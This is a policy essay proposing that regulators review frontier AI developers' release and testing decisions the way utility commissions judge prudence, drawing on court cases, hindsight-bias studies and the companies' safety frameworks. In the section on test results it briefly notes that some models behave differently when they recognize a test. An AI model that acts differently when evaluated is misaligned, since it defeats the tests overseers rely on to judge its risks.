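# Retrospective prudence review as a way to hold AI developers to their safety commitments

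## How utility regulators look back at decisions, and why AI safety promises invite the comparison

In a prudence review, a regulator looks back at a company's decision and judges whether it was reasonable given what managers knew, or could have known, at the time. In the United States, state public utility commissions use these reviews to decide which of an electricity or gas company's costs its customers should pay. If a decision fails the review, the commission refuses to let the company recover the cost from customers, which is called a disallowance, and shareholders bear the loss.

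Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made public promises about how they will test, secure, limit or delay those models. Judging a developer's conduct under such a promise usually means asking whether a past decision, such as releasing a model, skipping a test or postponing a safeguard, was reasonable given the information available at the time. Utility commissions have answered this kind of question for over a century. But they do so within a commercial arrangement that AI developers have never entered, and that arrangement explains much of how their reviews work.

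### How a utility earns its money

An electricity network is expensive to build but fairly cheap to extend to one more customer, so a second set of wires down the same street would mostly be waste. States therefore grant one company a monopoly over a territory. In exchange, the company must serve everyone there and accept control of its prices and investments. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes this as a bargain, but qualifies the economics behind it with "or so the theory goes." The early twentieth-century reformers quoted in Beecher's *The Prudent Regulator* (2008) had fewer doubts. They thought competition could not possibly regulate such companies, which left a choice between regulating them and running them publicly. Most states chose to regulate. According to CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators*, their commissions set the prices utilities may charge, approve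 infrastructure upgrades and write operating rules.

A commission sets prices so that the company can collect a target sum each year. Leaving taxes aside, the sum is roughly:

yearly revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the investments on which the commission lets the company earn a return. Investors recover the investment itself in yearly installments through depreciation.

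Suppose a utility builds a plant for $1 billion that competent managers would have built for $600 million, and the allowed return is 8%. If the whole cost enters the rate base, customers pay an extra $32 million in the first year as a return on the wasted $400 million, and they also pay back the $400 million over the life of the plant. The company therefore earns more than it would have if it had built the plant for $600 million. An ordinary manufacturer that overspent like this could not simply raise its prices, because buyers would go elsewhere, but a utility's customers cannot switch supplier. The commission therefore has to ask whether the company should have spent the money. If it disallows the $400 million, the company loses what *The Pig in the Python* (Baumol and Sidak, 2002) calls a return both "of" and "on" that part of its investment.

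Most companies never face this kind of questioning. Under the American business judgment rule, courts defer to managers who decided honestly, with due care and on some reasonable basis, even if the decision turned out badly. The law is stricter when one person controls a decision and someone else stands to lose by it.

### From trustees to nuclear plants

That more demanding strand of law is older than the electricity industry. *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s* (Burns, Poling and colleagues, 1985), a report from the National Regulatory Research Institute (NRRI), which does research for state commissions, traces the idea of prudence through several such relationships. A trustee invests money that belongs to heirs, a warehouse keeper stores other people's goods (a bailment), and an oil company drills on land whose owner depends on the royalties. In each case the law requires care on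 behalf of the person who has no say. It does not require perfection, but it forbids, for instance, deliberately exposing that person to a substantial risk of loss.

The Massachusetts commission applied the concept of prudence to a utility's rates as early as 1914. The Supreme Court had held in 1898 that utilities were entitled to a fair return on their capital, but lawyers elsewhere disagreed about whether to measure that capital by what the company had paid for its property or by what it would cost to rebuild. In 1917, Edwin Goddard, a Michigan law professor, proposed counting the sum "honestly and prudently invested" and charging losses from mismanagement to the stockholders. A 1922 article in the *Yale Law Journal* went further and described utility operators as trustees for both the public and their investors.

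Justice Louis Brandeis took up the proposal in 1923, in a separate opinion in a case about telephone rates in Missouri. He explained in a footnote that the aim was to exclude "dishonest or obviously wasteful or imprudent expenditures" and that regulators could assume an investment was reasonable until someone showed otherwise. This assumption is now known as the presumption of prudence. The majority of the Court did not follow Brandeis, and in 1944 the Court declined to prescribe any method of valuation, holding that the result of a rate order was what mattered. Prudent investment never settled the argument over valuation, but it survived as a narrower test of which costs belong in customers' bills.

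For thirty years commissions hardly used it. The NRRI team searched a standard digest of utility decisions for cases that made significant use of the test and found five from 1944 to 1953, one from the next decade and three from the decade after that. From 1974 to 1983 they found 42. (Their list gives four citations twice, so the number of distinct decisions looks closer to 38. The jump is enormous either way.)

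The cause was a run of expensive mistakes by electricity companies, which had ordered large plants, many of them nuclear, based on demand forecasts that proved much too high. Some plants went far over budget, and companies abandoned others half-built. At privately owned utilities, unfinished construction grew from 8% of net electric plant in 1967 to 36% in 1983, so a commission's judgment of one project could decide whether a company stayed solvent.

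When a plant ran over budget, prudence review mostly worked against the utility. Without it, the full cost of a working plant would often have gone into rates, however the company had managed construction. Companies usually invoked prudence themselves when a plant was abandoned. They argued that the decision to build had been sensible when they made it, and in most cases the commission let them recover most or all of the cost. Burns and colleagues conclude that many regulators used the test to hold utilities responsible for risks that management could substantially control, but not for other risks. An AI developer might find this protection attractive, because a company that took reasonable care and still had an accident could point to a finding that it had been prudent.

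A prudence standard also requires more of a company than obeying the law. In 1967 a federal appeals court considered whether an airline, TWA, could use public subsidy to cover its losses from a strike that its own refusal to compromise had prolonged. The judges wrote that TWA may well have acted within its legal rights, but that the issue was whether it had acted prudently, "a higher standard." They also conceded that officials reviewing past decisions have the advantage of hindsight, and that a regulator can slip from reviewing managers' decisions into making those decisions itself.

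### Prudent, or used and useful

Commissions also apply a "used and useful" test, which people often confuse with the prudence test. Under this test, a commission asks whether a plant serves customers now. A Pennsylvania statute, for example, keeps the cost of a new electricity plant out of rates until the plant is in service to the public.

An investment can pass one test and fail the other. If a utility began a plant on a sound forecast and cancelled it when demand collapsed, the decision to build was prudent, but the plant is not useful. A plant that runs well today may have cost twice what it should have because nobody supervised the contractors, in which case it is useful but part of its cost was imprudent. Some states require an investment to pass both tests, and some compromise. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), the Supreme Court described how Pennsylvania had sometimes let companies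 recover their capital in prudent plants that never ran, over time and without earning a return on it. Baumol and Sidak think regulators are too quick to call a plant useless, since idle capacity insures customers against a surge in demand. In practice commissions blend the approaches, and the NRRI's review found only a few cases that were decided clearly and solely on prudence.

The choice between judging decisions and judging outcomes matters more for AI than for power plants. A regulator who looked only at outcomes would pass a developer that released a dangerous model without adequate tests and happened to cause no harm, and would condemn a careful one for harm nobody could have foreseen. A prudence review could examine near misses, where safeguards failed but little or no harm followed.

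A prudence review of AI developers would also have to examine people's choices. Burns and colleagues object to the phrase "the prudence of a nuclear power plant," because only a decision, or the failure to make one, can be prudent or imprudent. Four decades later, *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes nearly the same complaint about AI safety and recommends that incident reports establish who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

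### What AI developers have promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety pledges to the White House, among them to have insiders and outside experts test models before release. By late 2024 the companies were reporting progress on the pledges, while some of their former employees and board members were warning Congress (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*).

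In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models. Four more joined later. In these protocols, called safety frameworks, a developer says which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The first framework had already appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

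Most AI developers' safety commitments have an if-then form. If tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer will add specified protections before going further. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, is a typical example. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A model would reach the "Critical" threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and for such a model OpenAI also promises safeguards during development.

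The frameworks are less uniform than that example suggests. All twelve contain measures to protect deployed models from misuse, and all twelve provide for their own revision. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. California has since required large developers by law to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer still writes its own. *The Conscience Fallacy* objects that the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds, and then judges whether its own safeguards are good enough.

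In principle, an if-then promise suits retrospective review fairly well because it specifies an event and the action that should follow. An outsider can later ask what the company knew about the event and why it did or didn't take the action.

The stronger reason for the comparison is that in both cases the risk falls on people who did not choose it. A household in a utility's territory did not choose the reactor that doubled its bill. Someone harmed by a pathogen that a model helped to design would have had no part in the decision to release the model, and might never have been a customer. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) makes the familiar economic argument that if frontier systems do great harm to outsiders, their developers' incentives will diverge from the public interest and the developers will need close oversight. It adds that regulators know much less than the companies do, and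 so favors leaving developers responsible for working out adequate safety practices. Prudence review divides the work in a similar way, because the company runs its business and afterwards has to justify what it did.

### The missing bargain

The first serious obstacle to the comparison is that a utility accepts review in exchange for a protected market and a reasonable assurance of recovering its costs. It must also ask the commission whenever it wants higher rates, and these rate cases give the commission regular occasions to examine what the utility has been doing.

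Frontier developers have no protected territory, and no regulator sets their prices. If a developer wastes a billion dollars on a training run, its investors already bear the loss, so a commission has nothing to disallow. People worry about harms to outsiders, which never appear in a bill that a regulator could reduce. Developers also make no routine revenue filings in which a public body could review their safety decisions.

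A legislature could create a different kind of bargain. The nearest published proposal is Ball (2025), in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, would certify frontier developers that chose to take part. In exchange, the developers would gain protection from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. This protection would be their benefit under the bargain, as the monopoly is for a utility. The history of utilities gives some reason for caution about any such deal, because companies under review have a strong incentive to influence their reviewers. Beecher quotes Franklin Roosevelt's 1932 complaint that utility corporations had in many cases secured the selection of the commissioners.

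Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to apply utility prudence review to AI developers. Discussions that connect the two subjects are about electricity. PYMNTS, for example, lists "investment prudence" among the old regulatory questions that data centers have revived, as states work out who should pay for the power plants that serve them.

Many writers have borrowed other parts of utility law. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, offers a primer on applying the field to AI and stresses that lawmakers have always decided which industries belong in it by family resemblance rather than by checklist. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* suggests that the companies' existing commitments could grow into a standards and enforcement body like the one for the power grid. New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*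 reports that Google has proposed a similar body, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, that would verify compliance before the most advanced models reach the US market. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, reports proposals to make the voluntary commitments binding. These ideas mostly concern rules and checks that apply in advance.

Work on negligence law also considers how to judge AI developers' decisions after the fact. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a "reasonable AI developer" standard that would hold a company to the conduct of a prudent expert, and cites cases in which manufacturers' internal risk assessments served as evidence of hazards they knew or could have known about. The wording is very close to a utility commission's. However, a negligence lawsuit generally requires that someone has already been harmed.

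Scholars of utility law may have good reason to focus on rules set in advance. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that after-the-fact enforcement, as in antitrust law, lets abusive practices run for years, proceeds one case at a time, and leaves technical questions to judges with little expertise in them. They want advance rules alongside such enforcement. A commission with its own expert staff would address the problem with judges. Delay is harder to address, because a disallowance can still spare customers the cost of a badly managed plant years after the mistake, while a finding that a developer should not have released a model may come long after the harm.

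## The test: what a reasonable manager would have done with what could be known

A review may come years after a decision, but commissions try to judge the decision as it looked at the time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity prices, gives managers broad discretion and asks whether a reasonable utility management would have incurred the same costs "in good faith, under the same circumstances, and at the relevant point in time." This wording appears in *Violet v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1986), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a FERC order. In Ohio, a prudent decision is one that a reasonable person would have made given conditions that "were known or reasonably should have been known" when the decision was made, according to the Ohio Supreme Court's *City of Cincinnati v. Public Utilities Commission*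 (1993).

The First Circuit added that managers answer for what they knew "or could have known." Taken literally, that is harsher than Ohio's phrase, because a company could find out almost anything if it spent enough. Both phrases make more sense when read as covering what a reasonable effort would have found.

To apply either wording, a commission identifies the decision and the date it was made. It then works out what managers knew or could have found out by that date, lists the alternatives they had, and compares their choice with what a reasonable manager would have chosen.

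### One plant, two verdicts

The outcome of the *Violet* case depended on which decision was under review. Boston Edison owned 59% of Pilgrim II, a nuclear plant planned for Plymouth, Massachusetts, and New England Power owned about 11%. A 1972 agreement gave Edison control over almost everything, including whether to cancel. Edison cancelled the plant in September 1981, after licensing delays and rising costs. Massachusetts regulators found that the uncertainty had become intolerable by June 30, 1980, and refused to let Edison recover what it spent on the project after that date. They objected to Edison's decision to continue for another fifteen months.

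New England Power then asked FERC to let it recover its own spending from the same fifteen months. It had agreed not to dispute that Edison had been imprudent. The administrative law judge who first heard the case concluded that Edison's imprudence carried over to New England Power, based on the 1972 agreement in which New England Power had given up control and nearly all right to sue. FERC reversed the judge. In FERC's view, the decision under review was New England Power's choice to stay in the project from July 1980 on.

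New England Power had good evidence on that question. It expected demand to grow and had been forced to cancel two nuclear plants of its own. It was worried about imported oil, and the federal government was pressing it to use other fuels. Its share of the spending was about $187,000 a month, or some $2.8 million in total. When Edison ran into financial trouble, New England Power called a meeting of the owners and began periodic audits. The First Circuit upheld FERC's decision.

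So one owner was imprudent not to leave by the end of June 1980, while another was prudent to stay. The contrast comes partly from how the case was litigated, since nobody challenged New England Power's evidence and the court only had to find that FERC had enough of it. But the reasoning seems sound, because the two companies had different needs and different powers over the project. Similarly, a review could find an AI developer imprudent but a company that built a product on its model prudent, if that company had checked the model as well as an outsider could.

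The court did not decide whether signing a bad contract in 1972 could itself have been imprudent, because it saw little evidence that New England Power would have acted differently after 1980 under a better one. But FERC's wording lets a reviewer go back to when a company committed itself to a cost, which could matter for AI. If a developer promises a customer in January that a model will be ready in June, with heavy penalties for lateness, then by June a delay may look unreasonably expensive. A reviewer who looked only at June would miss the mistake of agreeing to those terms in January.

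The Edison example concerns the decision to continue a project. Burns and colleagues report that several state commissions judge the prudence of decisions that managers make, or fail to make, during construction. Massachusetts regulators described a utility as having to operate "at each step of the way prospectively." Whenever managers learn something important, they must decide again whether to continue, and money already spent is no reason to do so. Following an unchanged plan can therefore become imprudent, even if the plan was prudent at the start.

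### What managers could have known, and what else they could have done

Burns and colleagues want reviewers to collect the data, tools and circumstances that entered into a decision or could have. But they say a reviewer should not run old data through a new kind of computer model if that kind did not exist at the time, or if nobody could reasonably have expected managers to use it.

With AI this limit would come up constantly, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of models that are already on the market. Suppose a researcher discovers in October that a certain prompt gets dangerous help from a model released in March. The model was already dangerous in March, but the developer may not have been able to know that then. If a widely read paper had described the technique in February, the developer would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known.

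Managers may also have to notice trends. When staff of the Michigan commission reviewed the Fermi-2 nuclear plant in the 1980s, they accepted that a prudent decision could turn out wrong because of unforeseen events. But nuclear safety rules were changing so often that the staff expected managers to anticipate some of the changes. By the same logic, a developer whose models have become more capable with every release would struggle to argue that it didn't foresee the next improvement.

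A choice is unreasonable only if a better one was available, so a commission also needs to know the alternatives. The 1993 Ohio ruling concerned Zimmer, an unfinished nuclear plant that its three owners decided in 1984 to convert to coal. A 1985 settlement had disallowed $861 million and resolved the issue of the nuclear spending, but it left open whether Cincinnati Gas & Electric (CG&E) should have abandoned Zimmer and built a coal unit at East Bend, a Kentucky site it shared with one of its partners. The city of Cincinnati argued that East Bend would have been cheaper.

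The city's financial expert testified that CG&E could have afforded to finish East Bend by 1991, when the owners expected to need the power, but he or she had not considered engineering, contracts or permits. A company witness said the plant could not have been finished before 1995. The city replied that CG&E could have bought power from its neighbors in the meantime, but its witness admitted relying on hindsight, and analyses from the time of the decision showed that the supply of such power was uncertain. The court also disregarded power sales that other companies had arranged in 1987 and 1990, because nobody could have counted on them in 1984. It concluded that East Bend was not a real option and upheld CG&E's choice.

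The Ohio commission had still called CG&E's decision-making "less than adequate" and lowered the company's rate of return. It declined to cut the plant's value for imprudence, because earlier exclusions had already reduced that value to roughly what a coal plant on a new site would have cost. The commission thus penalized a poor process even though it had led to a defensible choice. An AI developer could easily end up in the same position if it released a model without serious analysis, but a careful competitor would have released it too. A regulator mainly concerned about the next model would want to put the bad process on record.

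Comparing a company with a reasonable manager is easier when there are real managers to look at. Cincinnati Gas & Electric lost a case over a customer service computer system that it had started in 1987 and expected to finish by mid-1990. According to the Ohio Supreme Court's decision in *Cincinnati Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1999), the company had spent $47 million by the fall of 1991 on work it had budgeted at $24 million, and the system was half complete. An outside contractor then did the other half for just under $15 million. The commission doubled the contractor's fee and allowed $29.75 million for the whole job.

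The court blamed "institutional hubris," but the practice of other utilities was more useful evidence. At least ten had similarly complex computer projects, and all of them had sought independent professional supervision. CG&E knew, or should have known, almost from the start that the job was beyond its own staff.

### A release decision in numbers

An invented example shows how these steps fit together. A developer plans to release a model in June. It could delay the release to add a safeguard, which would cost $30 million and halve the chance that the model causes a harm of $2 billion. In March its staff put that chance at 1%, after all the testing that a careful company would have done by then. What the delay is worth is:

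expected saving = fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm

The safeguard would cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%, reducing expected losses by $10 million. Delaying to add it would cost $30 million, so a reasonable manager could go ahead without it. American courts have long used this kind of comparison in negligence cases. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) traces it to Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an injury multiplied by its size.

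In May, a new test result raises the estimated chance of harm to 6%. The same safeguard would now cut that chance to 3%, a reduction worth $60 million, and delay still costs $30 million. Keeping the June date is no longer reasonable, although the plan was reasonable in March. Delay breaks even when the chance of harm without the safeguard is 3%.

Neither verdict depends on what happens after the release. If the developer had only the March estimate of a 1% chance of harm, the release was reasonable even if that harm occurred. If it ignored the May result, the release was imprudent, even though there was a 94% chance that no harm would follow. A developer that delayed and added the safeguard would still face a 3% chance of harm, but it would have done nothing wrong if that harm occurred.

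Now suppose that nobody ran the May test. It would have cost $1 million, and there was a one-in-ten chance that it would reveal the 6% risk. (For the overall estimate to be 1%, a clean result must then mean a risk of about 0.44%.) After a bad result the developer would have delayed, saving an expected $60 million for $30 million. A one-in-ten chance of that $30 million gain is worth $3 million, which is three times the price of the test. Counting expected harm as a cost, the developer's options were:

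| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Releases without testing | $20 million |
| Tests, and delays only after a bad result | $18 million |
| Delays without testing | $40 million |

Skipping the test was therefore imprudent, provided the developer could have known roughly how likely it was to reveal something. Again, this verdict doesn't depend on whether harm followed, or even on what the test would have shown. The test's result matters when a reviewer asks whether skipping it changed anything, a question the First Circuit found unanswered in the argument about the 1972 contract. Nine times out of ten, the result would have been clean and the release would have gone ahead anyway.

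These sums simplify the real decision. They treat the $30 million the developer would lose and the $2 billion strangers would lose as the same kind of money, although the strangers never agreed to the trade. They also convert deaths into dollars and cap the damage at $2 billion, when much of the concern about advanced models is about harms with no obvious limit. They leave out the users who would benefit from an earlier release, the rival who might release something worse in the meantime, and intermediate options such as a release to a few vetted customers. And a hundred releases like this one, each reasonable by itself at 1%, would on average produce one $2 billion harm.

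The 1% is the most doubtful number. If the developer's staff had given estimates in March ranging from 0.2% to 5%, some estimates would have been above the break-even point and others below it. A reviewer would then have to judge how the managers handled the disagreement.

### Can reviewers ignore what happened next?

This assumes that reviewers can put themselves back in March. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a medical journal's reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, gives reason to doubt it. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read the description with four possible outcomes. Each of four other groups also read a sentence stating one of these outcomes as fact, so most of the students in those groups read something false. All the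 students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

In one version of the experiment, students who did not know how a war between the British and the Gurkas ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had read it. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and reading an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it. It also changed which facts seemed important to them. A remark that British officers had learned caution only after setbacks seemed highly relevant to students who had read of a British victory, but much less relevant to those who had read of a Gurka victory.

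In a further experiment, Fischhoff told another 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, which is closer to what a prudence reviewer has to do. They overestimated what they would have known.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested the problem with a decision very similar to the release decision. In their study, 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could hire a winter operator to raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to cause a flood. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before anything had happened. Others heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged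 a bakery.

| What the students knew | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| No flood yet | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Flood had happened | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| Flood had happened, and the judge warned them about hindsight | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

The judge warned students at the start and end of the trial to consider how events might have turned out differently, but the warning had no detectable effect.

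The groups were small, and the students decided alone, without jury discussion or instructions on the burden of proof. The experiment is also better evidence that verdicts shift than of why they shift. One reason is that a trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning hearing does not. Another is that, among students who decided against the city, probability estimates were about the same with and without the flood, so some of them may have reached a verdict first and picked a number to fit.

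Commissioners are experienced officials, but the evidence on whether professionals resist hindsight bias is mixed. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges, most of them early in their careers. The judges read a criminal case with or without its outcome, and those who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. But in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich asked 900 American state and federal judges whether police had had sufficient grounds for a search. Judges who knew what the search had turned up ruled much like those who did not, although knowing the result distorted their estimates of what a search was likely to find.

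The German result is probably the better guide to prudence review. American judges can apply the many precedents about searches without estimating a probability. A prudence reviewer usually has to decide what managers could have foreseen, the judgment that shifted in both studies.

The replication record for Fischhoff's original finding is more mixed than it once was. Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, wrote that every published test had replicated the effect, across nearly 130 experiments. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 paper and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The same team repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect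 of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled effect of only 0.12. A 2024 paper that also failed to find the effect has a very similar title and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may describe a single study. The effect looks real, but smaller or less dependable than the older literature suggested.

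Even a moderate hindsight bias could change the verdict on a close decision. In the release example, the break-even risk is 3%. If hindsight doubled a reviewer's estimate of the odds, a 2% risk would look like nearly 4%, and a reasonable release would seem imprudent. A 1% risk would look like about 2%, which is still below the break-even point, but the largest shift in Fischhoff's data, which multiplied the odds by 3.5, would raise it to 3.4%. These figures are extrapolations, because the outcomes in the experiment had likelihoods between 6% and 44%. But Fischhoff also found that the report of an outcome changed people's estimates more when the outcome had seemed less likely, and a serious AI accident would be an unlikely outcome.

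### Hiding the outcome, or making use of it

The easiest remedy for hindsight bias is to warn people about it, but warnings mostly fail. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about instructing jurors before the trial. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, the methods that had worked at all made people state reasons why things could have turned out differently, whereas the judge in their own study only asked students to imagine other outcomes. Before any finding of imprudence, a commission could require reviewers to write an account of how the same facts could have led to a harmless release.

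A more thorough remedy is to keep the outcome from whoever judges the decision. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss splitting a trial so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn what happened. They think this may be the only complete remedy, but jurors would guess that there had been an accident because there was a trial. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest the smaller step of giving an expert witness only the information the defendant had. They concede that this cannot work in a famous case.

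Having experts judge AI developers' release decisions without knowing the outcomes looks practical in one important class of cases, near misses that never reached the news. A regulator could give outside experts the decision files from several releases, only some of which were followed by an incident, and ask which releases they would have approved. If their answers did not distinguish the two groups, a finding of imprudence would be hard to defend.

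Courts also have other ways to cope with hindsight. Rachlinski notes that they keep out evidence of repairs the defendant made after an accident, and turn away suits whose only evidence of negligence or fraud is a bad outcome. They may also rely on a standard that existed beforehand, such as a safety regulation or a profession's customary practice.

Courts have sometimes overturned a utility commission's finding for using hindsight. Burns and colleagues describe a case from the Crystal River nuclear plant in Florida, where a hook failed and a 2,000-pound test weight fell onto nuclear fuel assemblies. The commission called the utility imprudent for not checking the hook, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed the finding as hindsight. The reversal is debatable. It seems a reasonable person might check a hook before hanging a ton of metal over nuclear fuel, even without knowing that it would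 break, so a strict ban on hindsight can excuse carelessness.

Rachlinski's main example of a field in which courts failed to adapt is the law of trusts, from which prudence review partly descends. In eighteenth-century England, a trustee who bought anything outside a short list of approved investments had to make up the loss if it fell in value, so in practice the outcome decided the case. Rachlinski suggests that courts failed to adapt because judges recognize biases more readily in jurors than in themselves, and trust cases usually have no jury. Utility commissions also write their own procedures and find the facts themselves, so if Rachlinski is right, they are badly placed to notice their own biases.

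*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) objects to the whole effort to exclude outcomes, because a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose one developer in ten is careless and each of its releases has a 6% chance of causing serious harm, while each release from the other nine has a 1% chance. If a release causes serious harm, the probability that its developer was careless rises from 10% to 40%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 9.5%.

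An accident is therefore a good reason to open an inquiry, but an uneventful release is almost no evidence of care. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that a bad outcome can raise enough doubt about a decision to justify a full inquiry, but should not settle the verdict. Once reviewers have the test results and the memos, they can see whether the developer was careless, and the accident adds little evidence.

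### Why commissions do not simply defer to managers

Corporate law deals with hindsight more simply, because under the business judgment rule courts mostly avoid judging the decision at all. They do so partly because judges doubt their own accuracy in hindsight. As Rachlinski bluntly puts it, officers and directors are not liable for negligent business decisions.

Utility commissions have rejected similar tests. In 1964 New York's commission accepted a "rational basis" standard, under which almost nothing but fraud or complete irrationality would count as imprudent, but it rejected that standard in 1982. Commissions have also turned down a "normal business judgment" test. Burns and colleagues quote the New York commission's 1979 explanation that nobody was suing the company's directors for damages. The commission had to decide how much of the cost of a mistake customers should bear, and rules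 about what directors owe their company didn't help with that.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers, perhaps more strongly. Shareholders can vote directors out or sell their shares, and they profit when a gamble pays off. A stranger harmed by a model has none of these advantages. A developer could object that its decisions are as uncertain as any in business, that outsiders understand them poorly, and that constant second-guessing would hold back useful products. These objections have some merit, but FERC's wording already partly addresses them by giving managers broad discretion. Two companies can therefore make opposite choices on the same facts and both be prudent.

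How much care is reasonable also depends on the danger. The New York commission demanded a high degree of care in planning and supervising nuclear construction, partly because of the health risks of nuclear materials. Most people would expect at least as much care from a company whose model might help someone make a biological weapon.

### Judging without peers

Comparing a developer with a reasonable manager would be the hardest part of applying the test to AI. Scott Hempling, who headed the research institute behind the Burns report when he wrote Power Magazine's *Prudence*, warned that "prudence review depends on comparisons," and that comparison is difficult for new technologies, such as clean coal and smart grids, because they have few suppliers and custom designs. The Ohio court could compare CG&E with at least ten other utilities. Only a handful of AI developers are ever close to the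 frontier, though METR counted twelve published safety frameworks. The first company to build a model with a particular dangerous ability has no peers, because no other company has faced the same decision.

Even when a developer has peers to compare it with, they may all be careless. In the Fermi-2 review, the Michigan staff planned to compare the plant's cost with similar projects and to investigate no further if it was near or below the average. That saves effort and is sensible if the average project is reasonably well run. But in an industry where every company is hurrying, a company that hurried as much as the others would pass.

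Burns and colleagues cite a 1984 ruling in which a FERC judge held that no industry may set its own standard by universally adopting careless methods. A utility therefore cannot excuse its conduct by showing that it did no worse than its peers. The ruling, in a New England Power case, appears to be the one that FERC reversed over Pilgrim II, which weakens it as a precedent, but the reversal concerned the 1972 contract and did not overturn this principle.

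Customary practice is one of the better defenses against hindsight because it existed before the accident, which is why courts let doctors rely on it in malpractice cases. But it is a poor standard for a young industry under competitive pressure. A workable compromise might be to treat a developer that fell below its competitors' practice as very probably imprudent, and to give only modest credit to one that matched it.

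Disagreement among experts creates another difficulty. Forecasts of electricity demand were often badly wrong in the 1970s, but there were accepted methods for making them. Many commissions would not find a company imprudent for building too much if it had used the best methods available. There is no accepted method for estimating the chance that a new AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, and competent people looking at the same model could estimate that chance at one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

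Reviewers might then examine the process instead, asking whether managers heard from the pessimists and wrote down why they disagreed. This is worth asking, but if reviewers ask nothing else, any developer with good paperwork will pass, and prudence review will become very close to the business judgment rule.

Hempling also points out that commissions define prudence circularly and that their expectations of companies range from "tolerable" to "excellent." A commission without engineers as good as the company's will hesitate to judge it severely. Reviewers of AI developers could therefore be too harsh when they know that harm followed and too lenient when they do not understand the technology. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because hindsight has the most effect after accidents, while lack of expertise would do the most damage when nothing has happened yet and a finding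 of imprudence could still prevent harm.

Test results make both errors easier to make. The May result in the invented example was a probability, but real results aren't. If a model completes eleven of the twenty steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure, managers have to decide whether that is nearly enough to help a novice or still harmless. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

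Anyone who reads a test result after an accident will be inclined to see a warning in it. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A developer could protect itself and help its reviewers by writing down, before each test, which results would lead it to delay.

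## The yardstick: promises that AI developers write and revise themselves

A state commission judges a utility by a standard set in law, typically that its rates be just and reasonable, and managers who dislike that standard have to persuade the legislature to change it. AI developers answer mostly to safety frameworks they write themselves. Each developer also decides what its framework means when someone accuses it of a breach, and can publish a new version when the old one becomes inconvenient. Before reviewers could judge whether a developer had kept a promise, they would have to establish what it had promised when it made the decision under review, and what that promise required.

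### How much developers promise, and how much they can show

The most thorough check of promises against conduct covers the pledges to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the pledges' exact words, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each "yes" supported by its own publications up to the end of 2024.

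The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple, the last to sign, did worst, with four. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run a copy. Eleven companies scored zero there. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

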